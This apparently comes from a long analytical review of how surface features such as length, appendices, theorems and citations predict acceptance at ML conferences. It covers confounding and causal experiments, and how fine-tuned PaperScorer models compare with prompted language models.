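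The probe scored 61.1% on ICLR and 62.5% on arXiv. Both sets are balanced, so it beats guessing by 11.1 and 12.5 points. With a thousand or more test papers, the margin of error is at most three points. Surface cues therefore predict acceptance. The 2018 test set was too small to establish this.

The two probe accuracies are best read as a minimum for what counted features can achieve. Logistic regression adds up the features, so it can't represent how they combine, such as when a long appendix helps a theoretical paper but not an experimental one. A random forest could represent such combinations.

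### Reading a coefficient

Logistic regression works with odds. If a paper's chance of acceptance is $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. The model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of the features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots + b_{60} z_{60}$$

Each $z_k$ is the number of standard deviations a paper lies above or below the average on feature $k$. This puts word counts and title lengths on the same scale. The standardised coefficient $b_k$ is the change in log-odds when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

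Paper length has the largest coefficient in both probes, +0.47 on ICLR and +0.48 on arXiv. Take two ICLR papers that match on the other 59 features, and let the second be one standard deviation longer. Its odds are higher by a factor of

$$e^{0.47} \approx 1.60.$$

If the first paper has a 50% chance, its odds are 1. The second paper's odds are 1.60, and its chance is $1.60/2.60 = 61.5\%$. The size of the increase depends on the starting chance. The same factor raises a 30% chance to about 41% and an 80% chance to about 86%.

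The length feature is the logarithm of the word count, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the word count by a fixed factor. Konan and colleagues don't report the standard deviation. If it were 0.25, a paper one standard deviation above another in length would have 28% more words, for example 9,000 instead of 7,000.

Features that can only be 0 or 1 need another adjustment. For example, the feature for whether the text contains the word "ablation" has a coefficient of +0.14 on arXiv. If half of the papers contain the word, the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, so going from absent to present is a rise of two standard deviations. This multiplies the odds by $e^{0.28}$, or 1.32.

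The coefficient describes differences between papers by different people, and longer papers may also contain more experiments. These results therefore don't predict what would happen if an author added 2,000 words to a paper.

The probe appears to use the same cleaned text as Konan and colleagues' larger models. That text stops at the reference list, so an appendix printed after the references would not count towards length. The length coefficient mostly describes how much authors fit into the main text, and part of it may come from material they added during or after review. Refitting the probe on the original ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023 would show how much of the length effect existed before review.

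### The same cues in 2018 and 2026

The two studies used different measures of importance, so their numbers can't be compared directly. An ablation shows how much accuracy depends on a feature, but not whether the feature makes predicted acceptance more or less likely, which the sign of a coefficient does show. In the table below, a dash means removing the feature did not cause one of the six largest drops in accuracy.

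| Cue | 2018 drop, ICLR / arXiv (points) | Closest feature in the 2026 probe | Coefficient, ICLR / arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | 5.4 / – | Mentions of an appendix per page | +0.13 / +0.10 |
| Theorems | 3.8 / 1.0 | Theorems, lemmas, proofs and similar | +0.03 / +0.06 |
| Equations | 3.8 / – | References to equations per page | −0.01 / +0.01 |
| | | Mathematical notation per 1,000 words | +0.06 / +0.19 |
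| Recent references | 2.5 / – | Share of citations from 2024 or later | +0.09 / −0.15 |
| Mentions of references | – / 1.0 | Number of citation years in the text | +0.10 / −0.01 |
| Title length | – / 1.0 | Words in the title | −0.03 / −0.09 |
| Unique words | – / 1.1 | Paper length | +0.47 / +0.48 |

The appendix is the most consistent cue. Kang and colleagues associate having one with acceptance, and the 2026 coefficients are positive on both sets, though small. A coefficient of 0.13 raises a paper's predicted chance of acceptance from 50% to about 53%. The features also differ, since Kang and colleagues record whether the paper has an appendix, while the 2026 feature counts how often the main text refers to it.

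Theorems and equations predict acceptance less well. The 2018 equation feature may have counted references to equations, in which case its nearest 2026 counterpart has a coefficient of almost zero. Mathematical notation helps predict acceptance for arXiv papers, but only slightly for ICLR papers. Theorems are also weak predictors.

Two of the 2018 cues, the length of text before a citation and the phrase "state of the art", have no counterpart in the newer probe. Some of the probe's larger coefficients belong to features missing from the 2018 top six. Long sentences are associated with rejection (−0.18 on ICLR and −0.24 on arXiv), while references to figures (+0.18 and +0.10) and the word "ablation" (+0.09 and +0.14) are associated with acceptance. Claims of novelty, which many authors put in their abstracts, have a coefficient of only +0.01 on both sets.

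Sample size explains much of the difference between the studies. In a balanced logistic regression with unrelated features, the standard error of a standardised coefficient is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training papers. This is 0.014 for the 21,141 ICLR training papers of 2026 and 0.11 for the 349 of 2018. The 2018 error is nearly as large as the appendix coefficient, so Kang and colleagues could not have measured an effect of that size reliably with any method.

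The coefficient for recent citations changes sign between the two sets, from +0.09 on ICLR to −0.15 on arXiv. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Konan and colleagues count a citation as recent if its year is 2024 or later, regardless of when the citing paper was written, so a paper submitted to ICLR 2021 can't have any. Across the whole set, the feature therefore largely measures the date of the paper, and the sign change isn't good evidence that ICLR reviewers reward up-to-date references and other reviewers don't.

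On ICLR, the date alone can't predict acceptance, because half of the papers from each year are accepted. But Konan and colleagues balanced their arXiv set by venue, not year. If the implied rejects are newer on average than the accepted papers, recent citations will correlate with rejection even if reviewers ignored them. Fitting the arXiv probe separately for each year would settle whether this is happening. So would using Kang and colleagues' definition, which counts references from the five years before submission and therefore shifts with the paper's date.

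Citation style could also distort the arXiv result. The program searches each paper's text, without the reference list, for four-digit years. It finds them where authors cite by name and year, but not where they cite by number, as many computer vision papers do.

### When features overlap

A coefficient describes a feature with all the others held constant, which can be unrealistic when the features are related. The ICLR probe has three features for the abstract: the number of words (−0.14), the number of sentences (+0.23) and the average sentence length (+0.12). The number of words is roughly the number of sentences times their average length, so these coefficients can't be read separately as advice. An abstract can't have more sentences and longer sentences but fewer words.

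To work out how abstract length really relates to acceptance, one has to let the three move together. Suppose that when the number of words rises by one standard deviation, the number of sentences typically rises by 0.8 and sentence length by 0.4. Those two figures are invented for illustration. The net change in log-odds is then

$$-0.14 + 0.8 \times 0.23 + 0.4 \times 0.12 \approx +0.09.$$

Longer abstracts would correlate with acceptance even though the coefficient for abstract words is negative. The three coefficients can still be used together for prediction because they offset one another, but they can't be interpreted separately.

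In the probe, the share of distinct words among a paper's first 5,000 has a coefficient of +0.21, and the share of those distinct words that occur only once has a coefficient of −0.14. Papers that use many different words probably also use many of them only once, so the two coefficients partly cancel. In papers shorter than 5,000 words, the first feature also depends on length, because shorter texts repeat words less often.

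When features overlap, removing them one at a time can hide their importance. For example, a hypothetical classifier might score 61% with both word count and number of unique words among its features. If it is retrained without word count, its accuracy might fall only to 60.8%, because it can still use the number of unique words. Removing only the number of unique words has much the same effect. Each feature therefore looks worthless, but removing both might lower accuracy to 56%.

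This could explain why length dominates in 2026 but is hard to find in 2018. Kang and colleagues had no feature for total word count, but several of their features rise with it, including unique words, sections, references and equations. If one were removed, another could supply the same information. To measure what length contributes, they would have had to remove the whole group together.

Kang and colleagues tried logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties, both of which discourage large coefficients. When two features are nearly identical, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero, while an L2 penalty tends to divide the weight between them. A feature can therefore look decisive or irrelevant on the same data, depending on the penalty.

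A feature can also correlate with something the model doesn't include, such as the paper's topic. Fytas and colleagues trained a model on the text of reviews, rather than papers, to predict whether the reviewer recommended acceptance, and listed the 50 words it relied on most. The list included technical terms such as "variational" and "gan" (a type of image generator), which probably reflect the paper's subject more than its merits.

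They then trained a second version that first predicted acceptance from the paper's abstract, a stand-in for its topic, and used the review only to improve that prediction. Technical terms such as "variational" and "lda" disappeared from the top 50. Used alone, the new list predicted slightly worse than the old one, with an F1 score (a measure that balances the two kinds of error) of 59% instead of 60%. Combined with the abstract, it did better than the old list, at 64% instead of 60%, because it added to the information about topic rather than repeating it. Konan and colleagues' probe controls for topic more crudely, by including counts of topic vocabulary.

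### Comparing a coefficient with an accuracy

Konan and colleagues use the probe to argue that simple cues are weak. They write that the largest coefficient, about 0.48 for length, is "an order of magnitude below" what their trained models achieve. But the two can't be compared, because a coefficient is a change in log-odds and the models' results are percentages of correct predictions.

The two can be put on the same scale with an assumption. Suppose a score has a bell-shaped distribution in a balanced set of papers and its standardised coefficient is $b$. Predict acceptance for every paper above the average. The accuracy is then the average of

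$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b|z|}}$$

over all papers, where $z$ is the paper's distance from the average in standard deviations. For $b = 0.47$, this comes to about 59%. If length had no relation to the other features, it would get 59% of decisions right by itself, close to the 61.1% of all 60 features together.

The best fine-tuned model reaches 68% accuracy on ICLR, which would correspond to a coefficient of slightly more than 1. The coefficient for length is a little under half of that. This comparison is approximate because length overlaps with other features. Fitting a model to length alone would give the actual figure.

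Comparing accuracies is fairer. On ICLR, accuracy is 11.1 points above guessing for the probe and 18.3 points above guessing for the best fine-tuned model, so counted features achieve about 60% of the fine-tuned model's gain. On arXiv, the gains are 12.5 and 27.5 points, or about 45%. These percentages are rough because the fine-tuned models' figures cover only recent years and the probe's may not. Konan and colleagues are right that simple cues "do not cleanly separate accept from reject", but neither does the best fine-tuned model on ICLR, which is 68% accurate.

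It doesn't follow that 60% of what the fine-tuned model has learned is surface features. Two models can have similar accuracy but be right about different papers, and if good experiments take more words to describe, a model that judged experiments well would often agree with one that counted words. One test would be to pair each accepted paper with a rejected paper that the probe scores about the same. If the fine-tuned model still ranks the accepted paper higher about as often as it does for random pairs, it must be using something the probe doesn't count.

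## Why these features go with acceptance

The coefficients show that conferences accept longer papers more often, but not why. One explanation is that length reflects real work or care. A longer paper may report more experiments, and reviewers may reward the experiments. Another is that length itself sways reviewers, so they would favor a longer paper even without the extra experiments. A third is that a confounder, such as topic, year, resources or fluency in English, affects both length and acceptance. A well-funded lab, for example, might write longer papers and also have better ideas.

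Researchers can distinguish these explanations by adding the cue to a paper without changing the work it reports, or by comparing papers that match on the suspected confounder.

| Explanation | Add the cue, keep the research the same | Compare papers with the same topic, year and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Real work or care | Ratings stay the same | The association remains |
| Sway | Ratings rise | The association remains |
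| Confounder | Ratings stay the same | The association shrinks or disappears |

These explanations can all be partly true of the same cue, but they have different consequences. A cue that depends on a confounder is likely to be spuriously related to acceptance. A cue that sways reviewers keeps predicting their decisions. A cue that reflects real work is a reasonable proxy for that work, as long as authors have no reason to produce the cue without doing the work.

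### Length and appendices

Reviewers for ACL 2017 scored papers on several aspects and gave an overall recommendation. Kang and colleagues correlated the recommendation with each aspect score across 275 reviews of 137 papers.

| Aspect | Correlation with recommendation | Standard deviation of the aspect's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| Appropriateness | 0.30 | 0.4 |
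| Impact | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Meaningful comparison | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Originality | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Soundness | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The ACL 2016 reviewer instructions, which Kang and colleagues reprint, define "substance" mainly as the amount of work in a paper, with quality covered by other aspects. A paper gets the top substance score if it contains more ideas or results than most papers at the conference.

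If reviewers reward the amount of work, and longer papers contain more of it, a model that uses length is reproducing part of how reviewers judge papers rather than exploiting a quirk of one dataset. Length would still be a shortcut for anyone who wanted to measure originality or soundness, because reviewers' recommendations hardly varied with either.

Substance could account for the length effect, according to a rough calculation. The coefficient of 0.47 for length in the 2026 feature probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between length and acceptance. If length mattered only through substance, its correlation with the recommendation would be 0.59 times its correlation with substance. To produce a correlation of 0.23, length and substance would need to correlate at about 0.4, or somewhat more because a yes-or-no decision is coarser than a score. That is plausible, but Kang and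 colleagues don't report how substance scores relate to length, and the 0.23 and 0.59 come from different conferences.

The sample is also selective, because authors and reviewers had to opt in, and authors with poor reviews were probably less willing to. Losing the weakest papers usually lowers correlations, so if papers with serious errors are missing, soundness may look less important than it is. But the remaining soundness scores vary as much as the substance scores, so a lack of variation can't explain the difference between a correlation of 0.01 for soundness and 0.59 for substance. Chance can't explain it either, since the margin of error is about 0.12 for a correlation near zero.

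Each reviewer supplied both the aspect scores and the recommendation, so a reviewer who liked a paper may have scored it higher on every aspect. That would have raised the correlation for soundness too, so it can't be the only explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that length might sway the substance score itself. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of length at NeurIPS 2022, though on reviews rather than papers. They lengthened ten reviews without adding information by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

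Each of 458 evaluators, all reviewers or meta-reviewers at the conference, then rated one version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Scores for coverage, the criterion closest to substance, rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Meta-reviewers, who are more senior, also rated the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points.

The evaluators came from the same population that judges machine learning papers, so the result makes it plausible that length also sways reviewers of papers. It doesn't show how large the effect would be, since authors can't nearly triple a paper's length under a page limit, and reviewers may notice padding in a paper that they must criticise in writing. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on papers with human reviewers.

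Confounding by year is unlikely to explain the length coefficient on ICLR papers, because Konan and colleagues balanced accepted and rejected papers within each year. Their probe also includes some topic vocabulary, but it doesn't measure the authors' experience, money or computing power, any of which could make papers both longer and better. Longer papers may therefore be accepted more often because they contain more work, because length itself sways reviewers, or because their authors have more resources. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

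There is less evidence on appendices. The closest is from *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers with supplementary material, code or data attached were accepted 44.0% of the time, against 32.5% for papers without. Jung and colleagues call such material a decisive trust signal for reviewers, which implies that it sways them, but they acknowledge that their results are correlational.

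Their test pools nine years, so year could be a confounder. By their yearly counts, which leave out withdrawn papers, ICLR accepted 33.9% of papers from 2017 to 2021 and 41.6% from 2022 to 2025. If no paper had attachments before 2022 and every paper had them afterwards, the acceptance rate would be 7.7 points higher for papers with attachments even if reviewers never opened them. That is about two thirds of the reported gap. The real change was surely less extreme, but comparing papers within each year would show how much it matters. That comparison still couldn't distinguish an appendix of useful experiments from one that merely looks thorough.

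### Equations and theorems

Topic confounds the link between theorems and acceptance, since only some subjects need theorems. Suppose a conference accepts 40% of theory papers and 25% of applied papers, whether or not they contain a theorem. Suppose also that 80% of theory papers and 10% of applied papers contain one. With 100 papers of each kind, the acceptance rate is 38% for papers with a theorem and 28% for papers without, a gap due entirely to topic.

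*Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) develops a method for removing such gaps and applies it to PeerRead. The dataset doesn't label each paper's subject, so the method infers it from the abstract. A language model turns the abstract into a list of numbers $z$, and training adjusts this list to predict both whether the paper has a theorem and whether the venue accepted it. The method can discard anything in the abstract that doesn't help predict both, because it can't be a confounder.

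The model then estimates $Q(1,z)$, the chance of acceptance for a paper with abstract $z$ and a theorem, and $Q(0,z)$, the chance for a paper with a similar abstract and no theorem. The effect is the average difference among papers that have a theorem:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(1,z) - Q(0,z) \mid \text{theorem}\,\right]$$

In the invented example, $Q(1,z)$ equals $Q(0,z)$ for both theory and applied papers, so $\psi$ is zero and the false gap disappears. In the real data, Veitch and colleagues attribute much of the apparent effect of a theorem to confounding in the text.

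Their estimate depends on the assumption that the abstract contains everything that affects both theorems and acceptance. The subject is fairly clear from an abstract, but there is little information about the authors' resources or how carefully they worked. Having a theorem also affects what goes into the abstract, such as the mention of a proof, so holding the abstract constant could remove some of the effect that the method is supposed to measure.

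The language model must also capture the meaning of the abstract. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) studies the theorem question again with a different method and reports that a model trained from scratch failed to identify causal effects because it didn't capture the meaning of the text. That study counts any paper containing the keyword "theorem", which could include papers that only cite someone else's theorem.

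Jung and colleagues tested whether equations, tables and figures correlate with reviewers' ratings, not with acceptance. Their abstract links "balanced visual presentation" to acceptance, but their published tests of these features use novelty scores from ICLR 2022 and 2023 and contribution scores from 2025. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Count in the paper | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
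|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.035 | +0.104 | +0.093 |
| Figures | −0.063 | +0.076 | −0.013 |
| Equations | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.054 |

All of these correlations are small. The largest, 0.104, accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. Jung and colleagues capped each count at ten to limit errors in reading the PDFs. That probably weakens the result for equations, because a paper with twelve equations and one with eighty both count as ten.

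Papers with more tables tend to get higher ratings for empirical novelty and slightly lower ratings for technical novelty, as one would expect if papers with many tables are mostly experimental. If tables simply impressed reviewers, they should raise every rating. The pattern therefore fits better with tables reflecting real work, or with confounding by the type of paper, than with a general tendency to reward visible effort. The correlations between equations and novelty ratings are too small to favour any explanation.

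*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports the best-known randomised experiment on mathematics as a cue. Eriksson recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and showed them two abstracts from published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and meant nothing in context. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

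| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall advantage is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience of reading research didn't protect them. Technical training may have, but the margin of error for the mathematics, science and technology group, about −6 to +3 points, doesn't exclude a small effect. Eriksson cites a similar 2008 result by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. There seems to be no published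 replication of the equation experiment.

Machine learning reviewers mostly resemble the group that showed no effect in Eriksson's experiment. But the experiment used a meaningless equation, and these reviewers rarely see nonsense. A correct theorem that has little to do with a paper's main claim is much harder to dismiss, and the experiment didn't test that case. Topic is therefore the best-supported explanation for why theorems go with acceptance, though nobody has properly tested whether correct but unnecessary mathematics sways expert reviewers.

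### Citation habits

Recent references could show that the authors know the current literature and have compared their method with the latest ones. They could also sway a reviewer who glances at the bibliography, especially one who finds their own recent paper there. Or they could be a sign of a new and popular topic, which has few old papers to cite.

Jung and colleagues measured the age of references relative to the year of submission, which avoids the fixed 2024 cut-off that made the 2026 probe hard to interpret. They again compared reference age with novelty ratings, not acceptance.

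| Reference measure | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | +0.042 | −0.090 |
| Share from the last two years | −0.009 | +0.085 |
| Share older than five years | +0.020 | −0.086 |

One study describes recent references as significantly boosting empirical novelty. A regression gives an odds ratio of 2.59 for the share of recent references, which compares a paper that cites only recent work with one that cites no recent work. Raising the share by ten percentage points, say from 40% to 50%, multiplies the odds by only about 1.10.

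The difference between the two kinds of novelty counts against the idea that recent references simply sway reviewers, as it did for tables, because a reviewer impressed by a fresh bibliography should rate the paper higher on both. The difference could reflect real work, since an experiment seems newer if it includes the latest methods. It could also reflect topic, since fast-moving subjects may produce many new experiments and fewer new techniques. Jung and colleagues don't adjust for topic, so their data can't separate these two explanations.

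The ACL 2017 scores only slightly support the idea that reviewers reward good use of the literature. Scores for meaningful comparison, which covers whether the references are adequate and the results are compared with the best earlier approaches, had a correlation of 0.15 with the recommendation. It appears that no one has randomly changed a paper's references and asked human reviewers to judge it. So none of the three explanations for citation habits has been ruled out, and the effect they would have to explain is small.

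### Wording

Topic affects wording even more directly than it affects theorems. Fytas and colleagues used the abstract to account for topic in their second model. They call the model's word list a deconfounded lexicon, meaning words that add to what the topic already predicts. The words come from reviews of ICLR 2017 papers, and the model predicts whether a reviewer scored the paper above 5 out of 10.

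Their most successful version has five steps:

1. A language model trained on scientific text turns each word of the review into a list of numbers. A second network combines the words and gives each an attention weight, which determines how much that word counts.
2. A separate branch of the model reads the paper's abstract and predicts the reviewer's verdict from it alone.
3. A final layer takes that prediction together with the encoded review and makes a second prediction.
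4. Training reduces the errors of both predictions at once. The abstract branch already accounts for topic, so the review branch gains most by giving weight to words that add something else.
5. After training, the researchers average each word's attention weight over the test reviews and keep the top 50.

To check the list, they fit one logistic regression to the abstract alone and another to the abstract plus the 50 words. The list's informativeness coefficient is the drop in prediction error from the first to the second, which was 0.025 for the ordinary list and 0.091 for the deconfounded one.

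The words on the deconfounded list include "novelty", "carefully", "systematically", "convince", "sufficiently" and "explain". Fytas and colleagues conclude that originality, soundness and clarity lead reviewers to recommend acceptance. "Theorem" is on the ordinary list but not the deconfounded one, which is consistent with the evidence that topic explains much of that word's link to acceptance. But "adagrad", the name of a training algorithm, is on both lists, so the method doesn't completely remove the effect of topic.

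The surviving words also include "tease", "gray" and "sell", which suggests a lot of noise. Judging by the accuracies that Fytas and colleagues report, the test set had 132 reviews, so one or two reviews may account for some of the words. Fytas and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all.

Interpreting the list causally requires four assumptions. The subject must be the only confounder, the abstract must be a good proxy for the subject, and the language model must extract the subject from the abstract. The outcome must also be a fixed function of the review's text and the confounder, plus random noise. The first assumption is the weakest, because reviewers knew who the authors were and might have given famous authors both kinder words and better scores.

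Even if every assumption held, the lexicon would describe only the reasons reviewers give. A reviewer swayed by a long appendix and one who had checked every experiment would probably both praise the paper as "comprehensive", so a reader couldn't distinguish them from the review text.

Jung and colleagues compared readability with acceptance, not with novelty or contribution ratings. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT, which came after the ICLR 2023 deadline.

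| Measure | Correlation with acceptance, 2017–2023 | Correlation with acceptance, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | −0.005 | −0.166 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | +0.020 | −0.092 |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade (higher is harder) | −0.021 | +0.102 |
| Gunning Fog Index (higher is harder) | −0.034 | +0.158 |
| Vocabulary diversity | −0.061 | −0.023 |

Before 2024, the correlations are close to zero. The largest is for vocabulary diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so its negative correlation may only reflect the length effect.

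After 2023 the three readability indices change sign, and accepted papers appear harder to read. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models raised the general standard of writing and that reviewers came to prefer a professional, concise style. Their own statistics cast doubt on this. Besides each correlation $\rho$, they report the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, which counts the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper has the higher value. For $N$ papers with acceptance rate $p$, the two are related by

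$$\rho \approx \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\left(\frac{U}{N^2\,p(1-p)} - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

so anyone can solve for $p$ and recover how many papers the test treated as accepted. For 2017–2023 the answer is about 5,240, which agrees with the 5,249 acceptances in their yearly table. For 2024–2025 it is about 2,260, although the yearly table lists 5,967. ICLR accepted 2,263 papers in 2024 alone, so the test apparently counted every 2025 paper as not accepted.

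If so, the second column compares accepted papers from 2024 with a group in which seven out of ten papers are from 2025. Any change in writing style between those two years would look like a reviewer preference. The files may also distort the comparison, because Konan and colleagues could find the accepted 2024 papers only as camera-ready copies. The change of sign is therefore poor evidence about what reviewers want. The finding on long sentences may still be right, because long sentences also go with rejection in the 2026 probe.

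An experiment in economics provides better evidence. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, collected 30 papers from PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others, without knowing that any had been edited.

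The economists rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher in overall quality and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The research was the same in both versions, so the writing itself affected the experts' judgments. The effect was larger for papers that were originally badly written. Feld and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and found that clearer writing lowered the ratings. They consider their own result more reliable because they used more papers, professional editing, and whole papers instead of single sections.

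The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. Conference reviewers who read a paper more closely may depend less on a clear introduction, so the effect at ICLR could be smaller. Good writing is also a relevant cue, unlike padding, because reviewers are supposed to judge clarity.

The experiment also shows how fluency in English could confound other features. If fluent authors tend to write longer papers as well as clearer ones, length will predict acceptance partly because clarity persuades reviewers. It is still unknown why the individual words and phrases that classifiers count predict acceptance. A paper that contains the word "ablation" probably reports an experiment in which the authors removed parts of their method. Reviewers may reward that experiment, like the word itself, or accept more papers on subjects where such experiments are common.

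## What fine-tuned text and vision models respond to

Neural networks trained on whole papers predict acceptance better than counted features do, but the extra accuracy could come from the research itself or from subtler surface cues. The networks learn their own unlabeled features, so researchers can't ask why each one correlates with acceptance, as they can with counted features. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers change the network's input, its size or the conferences they test it on, and measure how much its accuracy changes.

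### First attempts with text and page images

Kang and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict aspect scores, such as clarity, from the first 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a paper, which usually end in the introduction. On average, the networks did only slightly better than predicting the mean score for every paper. This was a weak test of what text can predict, because the networks never received the experiments. The ICLR labels were also poor, because two of the researchers had inferred the aspect scores from the wording of the reviews. A 5% test split of the ACL section would hold only about seven papers.

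Huang, by contrast, used images too small for any text to be legible. He took ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on photographs, and fine-tuned it, meaning he continued its training on a new task. The training papers came from 2013 to 2017, and the test papers were 978 conference papers and 247 workshop papers from CVPR 2018. Overall accuracy was 92%, and he reports that a cut-off that rejects only the clearest cases would remove half of the workshop papers and 0.4% (four) of the conference papers. He calculates that this filter could have spared CVPR's reviewers 1,115 submissions, but this holds only if rejected submissions look like workshop papers.

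Huang also made heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to each prediction. In papers the classifier rejected, the maps highlighted unfilled last pages and the top right corner of the first page, where computer vision authors often put an eye-catching figure. In accepted papers, they highlighted such figures, detailed tables, equations and colourful images. The classifier gave his own paper a 97.4% probability of being bad, which he blames on its unfilled pages. An author can fill a page by adjusting the spacing, so this cue has nothing to do with the research. It is harder to tell whether a detailed table is a shortcut, since it may contain the paper's main evidence.

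Later researchers combined text with page images. *A Joint Model for Multimodal Document Quality Assessment* (2019) added page images to the text of PeerRead's arXiv papers, with separate networks for image and text, as Lin and colleagues describe. *MultiSChuBERT* (2023) fitted 12 pages into an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Adding images can show whether a paper's appearance helps prediction, but it doesn't explain why appearance helps.

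### How PaperScorer learns and gives its score

PaperScorer is a family of models that Konan and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, a series of openly available language models. The text version receives a paper's words, formulas and tables, but not its figures. The vision version receives an image of each page at about a million pixels. Both inputs stop at the reference list. The main models have 7 billion parameters.

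The prompt asks whether the conference accepted the paper and mentions an acceptance rate of about 30%. At the point where the answer belongs, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Training compares these probabilities with the real decision and adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more likely. The 7-billion-parameter models go through the training papers twice. Afterwards, the acceptance score comes from the probabilities of two tokens:

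$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{P(\text{Accept})}{P(\text{Accept}) + P(\text{Reject})}$$

If "Accept" has a probability of 0.57 and "Reject" has 0.38, the score is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.60, and the model predicts acceptance because the score is above 0.5. After training, these two tokens have almost all of the probability, so dividing by their sum changes the result little.

The accept or reject decision is the model's only training signal. A correct prediction counts the same whether it depends on a well-designed experiment or on a full last page, so training strengthens whichever cues best predict the decision.

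Konan and colleagues also tried to train versions that write out their reasoning before deciding. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. A correct decision earned 0.8 and the right format 0.2. On ICLR, these versions reached only 55.0% accuracy with images and 56.1% with text, and they accepted most papers. The researchers think a single noisy accept-or-reject label gives too little feedback for a model to learn long chains of reasoning. The accurate versions therefore give only a score, with no explanation for a researcher to inspect.

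### Accuracy beside prompted models

Konan and colleagues compared PaperScorer with general models given instructions but not trained on acceptance decisions. Where it helped, they tuned these models' accept/reject cut-off on a small separate sample. They also ran DeepReview, which simulates four reviewers, checks its own reviews and then writes a meta-review with a decision. The PaperScorer rows below use models trained on papers from the same source as the test papers.

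| Model | Input | ICLR accuracy (%) | ICLR AUC | Correlation with ICLR ratings | arXiv accuracy (%) | arXiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | Images | 68.3 | 0.736 | +0.48 | 77.5 | 0.843 |
| PaperScorer | Text | 66.0 | 0.721 | +0.47 | 74.2 | 0.815 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Images | 65.6 | 0.672 | +0.39 | 62.4 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images | 65.1 | 0.690 | +0.38 | 68.5 | 0.736 |
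| GPT-5.5 | Images | 63.4 | 0.692 | +0.40 | 68.3 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 64.4 | 0.681 | +0.37 | 66.0 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | Both | 61.2 | 0.711 | +0.44 | 60.7 | 0.739 |
| DeepReview, 14 billion parameters | Text | 64.9 | 0.667 | +0.38 | 61.6 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning | Images | 54.1 | 0.551 | +0.10 | 55.9 | 0.571 |

Fine-tuning raised the vision model's ICLR accuracy by 14 points, but its lead over the best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, is only 2.7 points. Konan and colleagues tested the lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 3.8 points on the papers both models scored, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.3. They report no such test against Gemini 3 Flash. If that comparison has a similar margin of error, the 2.7-point lead could be chance. Prompted models' results also vary between runs. When Konan and colleagues reran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 199 arXiv papers,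 about 11% of its decisions changed and its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. The fine-tuned model's 9-point lead on arXiv is far too large to be chance.

A trained model can outperform prompted models without understanding papers better. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that a simple model trained on titles and abstracts, without the experiments, predicted review scores better than language models acting as reviewers, though less well than human reviewers predict one another's scores. Training on past decisions teaches a model what a conference favours, which instructions alone can't fully convey.

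GPT-5.5, one of the prompted models, showed no sign of gaining an unfair advantage from remembered decisions, although its training data runs to December 2025, after ICLR 2025 published its decisions. Given only a title, it claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the 2025 papers and 7% of the 2026 papers. But it mostly claimed that papers had been accepted, and after a correction for that bias, its claims about ICLR papers were no better than chance. It was also no more accurate on papers it claimed to remember (58%) than on the others (65%).

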